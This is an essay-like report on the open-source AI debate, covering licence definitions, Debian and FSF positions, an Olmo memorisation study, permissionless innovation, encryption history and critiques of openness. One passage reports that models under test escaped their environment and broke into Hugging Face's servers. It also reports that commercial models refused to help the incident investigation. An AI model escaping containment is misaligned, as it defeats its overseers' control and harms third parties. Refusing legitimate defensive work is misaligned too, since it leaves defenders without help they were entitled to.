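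A dispute in California shows how hard it is to sort training data by owner. Assembly Bill 412 would make AI developers list the registered copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin argued in Techdirt in June 2026 that they cannot do this, because the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to check against. This difficulty supports the claim that few developers could certify every document in a web-sized dataset as free to share. It does not defeat the Initiative's definition, which requires developers to disclose where data came from but not who owns it.

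These replies justify withholding some data, but they do not establish that the resulting model should be called open source. The exception is also easy to apply too broadly. A developer may withhold data that it "cannot" share for reasons it can explain, and the Initiative has said that it will not review individual systems to check those reasons.

### What Debian and the Free Software Foundation decided

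Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, wrote the guidelines on which the Initiative based its software definition. In April 2025 one of Debian's developers, Mo Zhou, proposed in its *General Resolution* (2025) that a model released without its original training data or training program should fail the guidelines, even if its licence was free. Debian could then not put the model in "main", the section of its archive reserved for free software. An appendix on Debian's website said that such a model might still meet the Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

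Eight developers seconded the proposal. In the mailing-list thread *General Resolution* (2025), one supporter recalled that Debian had helped get Qt, a widely used software library, relicensed in 2000, and thought Debian could win again. The supporter also said that a main argument on the other side was the cost and difficulty of hosting raw data.

Others doubted the principle. Stefano Zacchiroli, a former Debian project leader, considered closed data "less nasty" than closed code. A reply to him in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) noted that Debian is unusual in requiring that everything it distributes be free. Many similar projects apply their rules only to code that runs, and accept game artwork that Debian would reject.

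Allbery (2025), a long-standing Debian developer, admitted that he had never thought the matter through. Debian insists on holding a program's source code in its own archive and does not accept a promise that the code exists elsewhere. It had not applied this rule to models' training data, and he could find no obvious reason in the guidelines' wording for the difference. Zhou later withdrew the proposal, which left the question open. Debian's vote on AI in August 2026 was instead about contributors' use of generative tools. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reports that contributors may use them if they review and understand what they submit.

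The Free Software Foundation took a firmer position. In a preliminary statement of October 2024, summarised in its *Free Software Supporter* (2024), it said that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data and the related scripts also respect the four freedoms. In its slides for the February 2025 meeting of FOSDEM, a free-software conference in Brussels, the Foundation conceded that the parts of a model that are not software have no equivalent of source code. It therefore agrees with the Initiative on the point that started the dispute, but it still demands the data because it thinks users control their computing only if they can retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it.

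Very few users could pay for that. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* is more hopeful, noting that hardware is now powerful enough to rebuild language models repeatedly. The argument about people who cannot read code also applies here, since users who cannot retrain a model benefit if somebody else can.

The Foundation has tried to use copyright to argue for the release of AI models. In March 2026 it said that Anthropic's training data included a biography of Stallman. The Foundation holds the book's copyright, and the book's licence requires derivative works to stay free. It urged Anthropic and similar developers to give users their models, training settings and source code, according to TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026). The licence would oblige a company to publish a model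 only if the law treats the model as a derivative of the books it was trained on.

### Two models and the four freedoms

DeepSeek R1 and Olmo make a useful comparison because both licences allow any use. The remaining differences come from what the developers published.

| Freedom | DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | Olmo (open-source) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Anyone can run it for any purpose | The same |
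| Study | People can examine its answers and weights, but cannot look up what it read | They can also search the training text and compare checkpoints from different stages |
| Modify | People can fine-tune it | They can also add or remove training text and resume training from an earlier checkpoint |
| Share | People can pass on the weights and their own modified versions | They can also pass on the code and data, so that others can repeat the training |

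People who only want to run a model lose nothing by choosing R1. The freedom to share is also similar in both columns, except for people who want to share how the model was trained. The Initiative's case for full release therefore rests mostly on study and the deeper kinds of modification.

### How Olmo memorised and forgot invented facts

The Initiative's example study shows what researchers can do with a full release. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wanted to watch a model learn a fact during its original training. They needed facts that could not already be in its training data, so they had GPT-4 write passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon.

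The researchers took checkpoints of Olmo that had been trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They resumed training with Ai2's original procedure and data, except that they replaced part of the data with an invented passage at chosen steps. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, others in ten different wordings, and others only once.

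After each step, the researchers gave the model unfinished sentences and measured the probability it assigned to the right ending. They used 1,800 of these tests. Some repeated a sentence from the passage exactly, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several sentences. To track forgetting, they calculated how much of the improvement remained:

retained share = (score now − score before the first exposure) ÷ (peak score − score before the first exposure)

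The score is the logarithm of the probability. A retained share of 1 means the model has kept everything it gained, and 0 means it has lost it all.

The model's score jumped each time it saw a passage, then the gain faded once the passage stopped appearing. The gain was largest on tests of exact sentences and smallest on tests that combined several. Forgetting was quick at first and then slowed, with the model losing roughly as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Facts accumulated when the next exposure came before the previous gain had disappeared.

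Identical repeats raised the score more than paraphrases did, but the model forgot them faster. For exact sentences at the middle checkpoint, the rate of forgetting was 0.25 after identical repeats and 0.21 after paraphrases. By step 2,000 the two groups had reached a similar level. This may help explain why developers get better models when they remove duplicate documents.

More training did not make the model quicker to learn from a single exposure. The version with 7 billion weights learned more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. When the researchers cut the number of text sequences per training step from 2,048 to 128, the model forgot faster.

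Chang and colleagues infer that a model may never learn a fact that appears in training less often than some threshold, however long it trains, because it loses what it gained from each appearance before the next. They estimated the threshold by extrapolating from lines fitted to their data, and they expect it to differ between kinds of facts. The faster forgetting of repeated text was measured, but the explanation for rare facts is still a hypothesis.

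The researchers chose Olmo because Ai2 had published its checkpoints, the order in which the model read its data, and the internal state of the program that adjusts the weights. They could also afford the experiment because they continued from a checkpoint instead of paying for a complete training run. With R1, they could not have compared stages of training or kept everything else the same.

The example supports more openness than the Initiative's own definition requires. A developer can satisfy version 1.0 with final weights, code and a good description of the data. Olmo was useful here because Ai2 released more than that. To repeat this experiment on a model released with only the minimum, researchers would first have to train a similar one from scratch.

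### Two proposals from the autumn of 2026

By September 2026 many companies were publicly defending open weights, and Steen-James responded for the Open Source Initiative. She agrees that open weights widen access and keep the market competitive. But she worries that policymakers will settle for open weights alone, when people also need the code and some account of the data to work out why a model gave an answer and whether to trust it. She thinks a recent rise in cybersecurity incidents makes such checks more urgent.

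She is right that the data helps, though it may not answer her question. It can show that a false claim came from a particular website, but it will often not explain why the model repeated that claim to one user and not another. The Initiative itself, in its answers, describes the behaviour of large models as often inexplicable. Her conclusion that open-source AI is "where the real innovation lies" is also hard to reconcile with which models people use. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open-weight.

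Recht's essay, published in October, is more ambitious. For him, open means "*everything* open", including how people make decisions during training. He thinks companies turned to secrecy because they had acquired training data illegally and did not want to disclose it. His list of what researchers need (people, data and compute) comes from his Berkeley colleague Ion Stoica.

He has met plenty of people who want to help. He cites Ai2, the open project Marin and, to some extent, Nvidia as evidence that developers can build datasets without violating copyright. He admits to unknowns about the data for later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Compute is the hard part, and he wants a large collaboration to donate and share idle machines. He thinks the obstacle is organisation, since the technology exists.

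Kelkar expects conflict over the participants' aims, but this may understate the engineering problem. Training divides one calculation among many chips that must keep exchanging results, and machines at different universities have slower connections than machines in one building. The participants would have to solve this problem before their differing aims mattered much.

Recht hopes for a fully open model as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.5. He predicts that within months of its release, outsiders would learn to train it a thousand times more efficiently, adapt it to many fields and examine it for safety. He takes the thousandfold figure from DAWNBench, an earlier public contest in fast and cheap training. Language models may have less room for such gains, because the companies that spend enormous sums training them already have a strong incentive to cut the cost.

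Recht's argument also limits how far this camp can compromise. Letting approved researchers inspect a developer's data in a secure room would be enough for checking results, but it would defeat his purpose because he expects the improvements to come from people whom nobody has selected.

### Who pays, and how far full releases trail

A company that publishes only a model's weights can keep its data and methods private for use in its next model. Publishing those too would help its rivals and make it easier for copyright holders to check whether their work was used. Full releases therefore come mostly from organisations that do not depend on income from selling access to a model. One is Ai2, a non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised a combined 152 million dollars for an Ai2 project to build open models for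 scientists. Mozilla describes another example, a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Public money could pay for more such projects, but Recht calls Ai2 and Marin "vastly under-resourced".

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains a model, so it has a commercial reason to share. Lambert notes that it still withholds some of the data for its Nemotron models, though it publishes much of it. In 2024, he argued in Interconnects' *Why I build open language models* for models that are "Not partially open, but truly open". By October 2026, the newest entry in his list of key fully open models was Olmo 3, from November 2025. His timeline of open-weight models had gained four entries since then.

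The capability gap is harder to measure, because most comparisons cover only closed and open-weight models. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and in late October 2026 Recht was still asking his readers to imagine a fully open equivalent. Unless he overlooked one, fully open models were at least eleven months behind.

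Scientists who need a complete release have to study models well behind the ones most people use. For some research this matters little. Chang and colleagues learned a good deal from models that were small even by 2024 standards. But their smallest model behaved erratically at its earliest checkpoint, and the larger one learned more from each exposure, so results from small models do not always carry over to large ones. Recht complains that small innovations on small models now have no impact. For questions about the newest systems, scientists may learn more from a stronger model, even if only its weights are available.

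## Permissionless innovation and the right to run a model privately

A start-up that wants to sell a legal assistant built on an open model needs the weights, a licence that allows commercial use, and some confidence that officials won't order it to stop. It seldom needs to know what data the model was trained on. Advocates of permissionless innovation care most about the officials, who they think should intervene only after somebody causes harm. Civil libertarians also defend open models, but on behalf of people who want to use a model without being watched and may never build anything with it.

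### From the early internet to AI

Nobody seems to know who coined the phrase "permissionless innovation." In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who wrote a book about the idea, looked into the phrase's origins. Some people credit Grace Hopper, the computer scientist and US Navy admiral, who liked to say it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. Thierer found no sign that she used the phrase itself, and he doubts she had regulation in mind.

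In internet policy, "permissionless innovation" meant that people could launch a website or an email service without asking whoever ran the network. The Internet Society's *Permissionless Innovation* uses the term to mean that people can market a new technology without first justifying it by existing business standards, though they must still obey some rules. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, turned this into a general principle for lawmakers, arguing that governments should allow experiments with new technologies and business models unless opponents make a compelling case that an experiment will seriously harm society.

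Thierer uses "permissionless" to mean only that innovators don't need the government's permission. Truth on the Market's *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (2014) objects to stretching the phrase to cover private contracts. So under this theory, a company that keeps its model closed does nothing wrong, and Stallman's complaint about proprietary software doesn't apply. The principle protects a developer's choice to publish weights but gives no reason to publish them. *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's* (Thierer, 2024), submitted to the agency's inquiry on open models, asks the government to stay neutral between open and closed systems.

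Thierer starts from the claim that nobody can foresee the best uses of a new tool. Until 1989 the US government prohibited commercial use of the internet. A 1982 MIT handbook for the ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, warned students that sending electronic mail over it for profit or politics was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer thinks the officials meant well but could not imagine search engines or online shops. People could see what the rule had prevented only after the officials opened the network to business, because nobody can count companies that never started.

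Thierer takes a related point from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, that if people may not act until they know the outcome, they can never act and are stuck with the dangers they already have. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer says that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and automobiles, which were all risky at first and became safer through trial and error.

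These examples show that a prohibition can do a lot of hidden harm, but they all involve technologies that turned out well. The errors were also small enough to learn from. When an early car crash killed a few people, manufacturers could change the next car.

Advocates of permissionless innovation also argue that prior approval favours companies that are already large. Thierer quotes an open-source developer who said that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not comply with proposals to license models before release. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over millions of customers.

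Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device such as a computer or a pen will never cause harm. A regulator who insisted on such a guarantee for AI would have to deny the public access to the models themselves and allow only narrow services such as ChatGPT. Howard expects that the few companies with full access would then become entrenched. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot inspect, adapt or control.

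Lawmakers could avoid some of this by exempting small developers and regulating only the most expensive models. But the rules would still affect a student who builds on a large company's open model, because the company might decide that publishing the next one is not worth the legal trouble.

Thierer concludes that policy should target "bad outputs and bad actors" and leave model development alone. He expects voluntary standards, best practices and negotiated codes of conduct to handle most problems, with binding law as a backstop for the rest.

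### What Andreessen Horowitz asks for

The most detailed application of permissionless innovation to open AI models comes from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In its April 2026 essay, Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault ask lawmakers to "regulate harmful use, not open source development". They point out that several organisations may be involved when an open model harms someone: one trains the model, another owns the hardware, a third combines them into a service, and a fourth sells a product based on that service. In most cases a16z would hold the product's seller responsible, and it would never make the model's developer liable for other people's misuse.

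Suppose a start-up builds a medical chatbot on an open model, and the chatbot recommends a lethal dose. It makes sense for the start-up to answer for the death, because it chose the purpose, had the chance to test for it and can withdraw the product. The model's developer may never have heard of the start-up. The case is less clear if the developer trained the model carelessly and every product built on it has the same fault, so an exemption for misuse does not settle who should pay for defects.

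The essay also warns against "bans in disguise", meaning rules that anyone who has published weights cannot obey. One example is a duty to revoke licences, which a16z considers impossible under an open licence, although Kühn disputes that. Another is a duty to take reasonable care that a model's actions can be traced back to it. The essay quotes Ben Brooks, then at the image-model company Stability AI, who compared this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

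Some of its requests are narrower. Laws that require disclosures about how a model was made should usually place that duty on whoever did the original training, since a developer who fine-tunes someone else's model may not have the information. A state should not regulate a developer based elsewhere merely because someone in the state downloaded the model.

Thierer favours neutrality, but the firm wants officials to praise open source, give it a fair chance in government purchasing, publish the government's own AI tools, pay for research and build shared computing centres. It cites research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent and saved consumers 25 billion dollars. Thierer would presumably ask why buyers who could save so much need the government's encouragement. The firm's answer is partly that earlier threats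 of regulation scared developers away from open releases, and it also points to competition with China.

A16z also has money at stake. The firm discloses in the essay's footer that it manages investment funds, and according to *Neuron Makers*, an online history of AI, it led a $415 million investment in December 2023 in Mistral, a French company then known for giving away its weights. The firm's interests are mixed, because venture capitalists also fund start-ups that sell products to the public, and its proposal would make those start-ups responsible for harm. But a rule that protects model developers from liability would be worth a good deal to an investor in them.

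### Encryption and the private user

Kelkar complained that open-source software freed developers instead of users. A16z would also mostly free developers, including entrepreneurs who build on other people's models. Civil libertarians focus on users' freedom, and their favourite precedent is the American government's attempt to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them.

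In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Under a system called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Critics objected that criminals and foreign spies would use other encryption. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the escrow. Few people bought the devices, and the government gave up on them.

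Officials were also trying to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country. Phil Zimmermann released his program PGP for free in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued over a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges sided with him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, so a system that made them get official approval before publishing it violated freedom of speech. The court later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the constitution protects source code as speech.

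This is hard to apply to a model's weights. The judges in Bernstein's case stressed that they were not calling all software speech, and they relied on the fact that people read source code. Nobody reads trillions of weights, but researchers do publish and study them to learn how a model works, which gives a court some reason to treat them as communication. Most people, however, download weights to run them. Coin Center, a Washington non-profit that defends cryptocurrency developers and users, raises the same difficulty in *America Should Out-Open China*, where it recommends a podcast on how the law should treat code that does something.

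A ban would face other legal obstacles, whatever the courts decide about speech. Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that American export regulations generally do not cover freely published software. A ban on a free model file under the president's emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

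Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center concludes from the Clipper Chip that people who use a deliberately weakened tool will eventually lose to criminals who use a full-strength one. He therefore calls safety rules that bind only defenders "friendly fire". His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial models it first tried refused to process the attackers' commands and code. It completed the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines, without sending the stolen passwords outside the company.

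This is good evidence that a closed model's refusals can hinder an honest defender. Companies with closed models could partly fix this by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version, but those teams would still have to send their stolen passwords to another firm.

Encryption is an imperfect precedent in other ways. It can hide the planning of a crime, whereas a capable model may write the attack code. One programmer could write PGP, but very few organisations can train a leading model, so a government that wants to control models at the source has fewer people to watch. Van Valkenburgh accepts that open models will help criminals as well as dissidents. He is betting that concentrated power is more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates", and he thinks the American constitution is based on the same bet.

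### The dissident's laptop

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in November 2026, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation illustrates this argument with an imagined dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions. A government can demand them, a spy or disloyal employee can steal them, and the company may comply with local orders to stay in business. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, she doesn't have to send her questions to an AI company.

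Closed services also usually require a credit card from a bank the provider trusts, which excludes billions of people. A government can block the website that hosts a model, so Gladstein goes too far when he says nobody can stop someone from downloading one. But once a copy is inside the country, people can share it on memory sticks, and censors can't switch it off.

His foundation has trained dozens of activists to use AI. He has seen them make apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He reasons that people need to use AI to fight a dictator who has it.

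Gladstein admits that AI on a person's own device is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone cannot run the assistants activists need. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, while many laptops have 16. The dissident can use a weaker model in private or a strong one on someone else's server. Open weights let her choose the server, perhaps one run by a foreign charity, but she still has to trust its operator. Hardware that hides users' questions from a server's operator could narrow the difference between open and closed models, though she would then have to trust the people who built it.

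In *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) argues that, besides protecting privacy, open models let outsiders try to undo censorship, which they cannot do with closed models. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the search company Perplexity fine-tuned a version to answer questions about them. Stanley does not know how thorough such repairs can be. Further training may recover knowledge that a model has learned but was trained to withhold, but censorship may be harder to undo if the developer removed the information from the original training data.

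Users have made this argument too. *Opensource AI Must Win* (TheAhmadOsman, 2026), a short manifesto credited only to a social-media handle, warns that people who can only rent intelligence from a few closed institutions lose both software freedom and "operational freedom", the ability to run, repair, adapt and preserve AI systems without asking permission. The threats it lists are mostly commercial, including changing terms, rising prices, unexplained moderation and withdrawn models. The result, it argues, would be a "subscription economy for cognition".

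The manifesto therefore uses the word "permission" more broadly than Thierer does. A provider that retires a model its customers depend on does not violate permissionless innovation, but it does take away their operational freedom. Besides open weights, the manifesto calls for open AI to be reproducible, governed by its community, and usable even if the companies that now publish weights change their minds or disappear. Anyone with a saved copy of the weights can keep running that model, but they cannot make a better one.

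Cryptocurrency users have a saying that people who do not hold the keys to their coins do not really own them. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* notes that some supporters of open models have adapted it to "not your weights, not your brain".

### The dispute over "AI communism"

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is head of strategic futures at OpenAI. After Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights, he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress, and that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism". Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that he described this future as "a dystopian hellscape". His reasoning is about investment, though the word "communism" attracted most of the anger.

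In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball had already described how leading labs pay for their models. A lab has only a few months after a release before rivals catch up and its profit margins shrink. Ball was criticising the government, because every week that officials delay a release shortens this period. A strong open model shortens it too, since customers can switch to something nearly as good for little more than the cost of running it. The lab then has less money for its next, more expensive training run. If private investors stop paying while people still want better models, the state has to provide AI as "digital public infrastructure". Advocates of public AI would welcome much of this outcome.

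Van Valkenburgh replied that nobody called Linux communist, although free software destroyed the profits of many proprietary programs. Ball answered that leading AI models, unlike ordinary software, need enormous amounts of capital. Van Valkenburgh said that the internet did too. Companies spent vast sums on fibre, data centres and undersea cables while the basic protocols stayed open, and profits moved to infrastructure, services and applications.

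Van Valkenburgh credits the writer Jon Stokes with the best version of the labs' concern, that cheap open models may leave some labs unable to fund their next training run from usage fees. He accepts this but argues that someone else would pay, since companies that sell hardware, hosting or workplace automation may find it worthwhile to fund a model that increases demand for their products.

His comparison with the internet has a weakness. The internet's protocols cost little to write, and the companies that laid its expensive cables charged for using them. In AI, the trained weights are one of the most expensive parts, and an open release gives them away. Moonshot can still sell access to K3, but so can rival hosts that paid nothing to train it. *Scientific American* describes a commercial reason to accept this. Moonshot had so little computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers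 three days after the launch, and other companies' data centres can run the model for customers Moonshot could not have served.

Stout thinks Ball contradicts himself. If customers value the best models, they will keep paying for them, and free alternatives pose little threat. If customers switch, the extra quality was not worth the price to them. This argument overlooks that a model can be worth far more to society than its developer earns from it, especially if a close substitute is free a few months later. Governments grant patents for much the same reason.

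Stout also considers the complaint that Chinese companies are selling below cost to ruin American competitors. This strategy normally pays off only if the seller can raise prices once its rivals are gone, and a lab cannot raise the price of weights that people have already downloaded.

In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert agrees with Ball that open models reduce the leading labs' profits and valuations, and so slow the arrival of the most powerful systems. He thinks this is good for society because it gives people more time to solve the problems that new abilities bring and keeps any one company from controlling the technology. Open models meanwhile speed up the spread of AI through the economy, because businesses can adapt them cheaply to their own work.

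The disagreement is partly about whether faster progress in the most capable models is worth having. Someone who agrees with Thierer that innovation matters more than anything else for long-run human welfare has reason to worry about the loss of investment that Ball describes. Lambert does not share that worry, and Van Valkenburgh expects other investors to make up the loss.

Ball's remark was not OpenAI's policy. A company spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models is "not an argument against openness" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026), and Lambert describes Ball as personally supportive of open models. Still, it would be naive to ignore who pays the people in this debate. Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has kept it shallow, and this dispute between OpenAI's strategist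 and a cryptocurrency lobby gives little reason to disagree.

### When punishment comes too late

Entrepreneurs and civil libertarians both rely on the law to punish harm after it happens. In Coin Center's words, "Bad conduct should be punished as conduct". This works only if society survives the harm and the police find the culprit.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out in 1984 when lawsuits after the event do better than rules beforehand. Lawsuits do well when the people taking a risk understand it better than a regulator could, and they have the further advantage of costing little if nothing goes wrong. They do badly when the culprit is likely to escape or cannot pay for the damage. A simple version of the calculation is:

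expected payment = chance of being caught × the smaller of the harm done and what the culprit can pay

If someone with $100,000 uses a model to cause $1 billion of damage and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, their expected payment is $10,000, or one hundred-thousandth of the harm. Prison adds to the deterrent, but a person can be imprisoned only for the rest of their life, and some attackers do not expect to survive.

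Open weights make it harder to catch people who misuse a model. Customers of a closed model leave the developer an account, a payment and a record of every question. Running a model at home leaves the developer none of these, which is why Gladstein recommends it. Dissidents depend on that privacy, but it conflicts with the entrepreneurs' argument, which assumes that investigators can trace misuse. A16z wants people who misuse models held accountable, but objects to making developers ensure that a model's actions can be traced.

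The firm can reasonably say that police don't need the paper company's help to catch people who write threatening letters. Fraud and many cyberattacks will leave evidence even if the model's developer has none, because thieves have to move stolen money and hacked servers keep records. A deliberately released disease might leave very little evidence, and identifying the culprit would not reverse the deaths it caused.

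Thierer makes an exception for such dangers. In Technology Liberation Front (2020), he writes that some existential threats may be real and serious enough to need binding law. In a draft chapter, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI*, he finds precaution easiest to justify when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. If any one of these conditions is enough, a regulator could hold back many models, but if a catastrophe must also be highly probable, a 5 percent chance of one would not qualify.

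His demand for evidence of concrete harm is also a problem when the harm is irreversible, because the first clear evidence may be the harm itself. Tests before release can supply earlier evidence, and Lambert wants the government to become much better at testing models independently of the companies that profit from them. A developer could accept compulsory tests without giving up permissionless innovation, unless the results decided whether it was permitted to publish.

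The camp's best answer is that if one country forbids its developers to publish weights, attackers can download a similar model from another. R Street's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* calls bans and pauses largely futile because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries continue. Honest defenders, who are more likely than attackers to obey a ban, would lose a tool that Hugging Face turned out to need.

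Stout would put controls at the companies that sell access to models, because they can see new accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of questions long before a regulator can. He also wants better security inside the labs and monitoring of physical infrastructure. These measures would do nothing about a model someone is already running at home, but they could make it harder for attackers to use the strongest models, most of which are closed.

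Lambert also argues that a new AI ability should do less damage by the time anyone can download it, because closed models usually reach it three to nine months before open ones. In the meantime, software companies can repair the weaknesses that the closed models expose, and governments can prepare for other dangers.

This is a strong case against a national ban on models that foreign developers already match. It is a weaker case for a developer to publish first, because attackers would then have no foreign equivalent to download instead. The delay also has to be long enough for users to install fixes. A company can repair a program in days, but hospitals and power stations may run old software for years, and Lambert himself calls even nine months "a very short timeline".

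He also acknowledges that the delay depends on restraint by the leading developers. He thinks that releasing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking skills, as open weights in July 2026 would have done relatively little harm. But he sees serious risks in openly releasing any model that is alone at the frontier, as Mythos was when Anthropic announced it. A rule that lets developers publish whatever they like would allow such a release, which would eliminate the months of preparation.

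## Opposition to dependence on large technology companies

While advocates of permissionless innovation mostly worry about government officials, other supporters of open AI worry more about the companies that own the leading models, the data centres and the products people use every day. A translation agency that relies on one company's closed model has to accept any change to the company's prices or rules, or find another supplier. The agency also sends the company its clients' documents. If the company sees no profit in improving its Welsh translations, the agency can do little about it.

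People in this camp want to stop a few firms from controlling prices, terms, data and the direction of research, but they disagree about whether open models help. Mozilla thinks they do, several well-known critics of large technology companies think they mostly don't, and a third group thinks they can help only if public institutions also pay for hardware and run services.

### Mozilla's hopeful version

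In October 2023, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a public statement in favour of open AI. The signatories said that openness would lower barriers for new companies, support independent research and let the public scrutinise models. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

With an open-weight model, the translation agency could take the same model to another host if its current one raised prices, and keep using its copy if the developer lost interest. New competitors could fine-tune the model for legal or medical translation without first raising the money to train one. An academic could test whether it translates women's job titles differently from men's without needing a company's permission.

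Switching would still take some work, because the agency will have written its instructions and checks around the way one model behaves. But changing hosts is much easier than persuading a company to bring back a model it has retired.

Mozilla's own history gives grounds for both hope and caution, because openness helped break Microsoft's hold on the browser market but did not prevent Google's. The project grew out of Netscape's release of its source code in 1998. A few years later, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of the market, and Firefox, which a small organisation built in the open, took a large share of it. Google's Chrome then overtook them both and came to dominate the market, even though most of its code is open source too. Mozilla has long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

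### Why the sceptics expect little from openness

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) observe in *Open (For Business)* that, as the European Union was drafting its AI Act, the loudest demands to exempt open-source AI came from many of the large companies that open AI was supposed to threaten. They infer that these companies did not feel very threatened.

They agree that the most open systems let outsiders examine, reuse and build on a model. They consider such openness necessary for a fair market but not sufficient, because a company needs much more than a model to compete. In a footnote, more than one of them doubts that anyone can ever democratise AI.

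They also doubt that people will inspect a system just because they are free to. Their example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source encryption software that protected about two-thirds of websites. Anyone could read the code, but the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations, and the flaw went unnoticed for too long. After it was discovered, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others each gave $300,000. Heartbleed is a good argument for paying auditors but hardly one against open code, since outsiders found the flaw by examining the software.

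In *Open Source*, an interview from February 2026, Whittaker (2026) argues that the case for open-source AI is mostly "vibes-based" reassurance for people who are right to worry about the power of a few companies and two governments. She thinks politicians accept it because they want to be remembered as winners, and because celebrating openness is easier than telling voters that it won't give them what they need. She says company directors who would sharply criticize a bad set of accounts ask no questions about AI because they are afraid of looking ignorant.

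She may be right about these motives, but people can believe something for bad reasons and still be correct. Her case depends on what happens at each stage of building and selling AI.

### What releasing the weights changes at each layer

The sceptics are most convincing about computing power, which companies need both to train a model and to run it. An open release spares other people the cost of training that model, but it does not help them train the next one. Running a model can also be expensive. Widder and colleagues cite a rough estimate from 2023 that a week of running ChatGPT cost more than training GPT-4, the model behind it. Stanford researchers took down their public chatbot partly because of the cost, even though its model, Alpaca, was small enough to run on a laptop.

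Much of the software that makes the chips run efficiently is also proprietary. Most developers train models with CUDA, which Nvidia owns and which works only on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's open-source alternative, Triton, also worked only on Nvidia's chips in 2023, but has since added support for AMD's. Releasing a model's weights lets customers choose among hosts, which compete on price. But the hosts still have to buy or rent chips, so some of the developer's power passes to the chipmaker.

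An open-weight release leaves out the training data. Public datasets exist, but they need a lot of preparation. BigScience combined 498 of them to train BLOOM and filtered out spam and other noise partly by hand. Open weights do give users more control over the questions they type, since people who run their own copy of a model can keep those questions private.

People whose language or writing was used to train a model may gain nothing from its release. Paul Azunre, who founded the open-source project Ghana NLP, warned African researchers that the open-source movement championed by rich companies could become "a mechanism for continued exploitation of our human capital and continent". Te Hiku Media guards its Māori recordings for much the same reasons.

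Releasing weights also does nothing for the workers who label data and rate a model's answers. Through the contractor Sama, OpenAI hired people in Kenya to read disturbing text for low pay so that it could train its models to avoid such text. Anyone who downloads a model benefits from this kind of work for free, and the workers have no say in how people use the model. Widder and colleagues remark that critics rarely call a model closed because its developer hides its labour practices. The Open Source Initiative's later definition requires developers to explain how they labelled their data, but not what they paid the workers.

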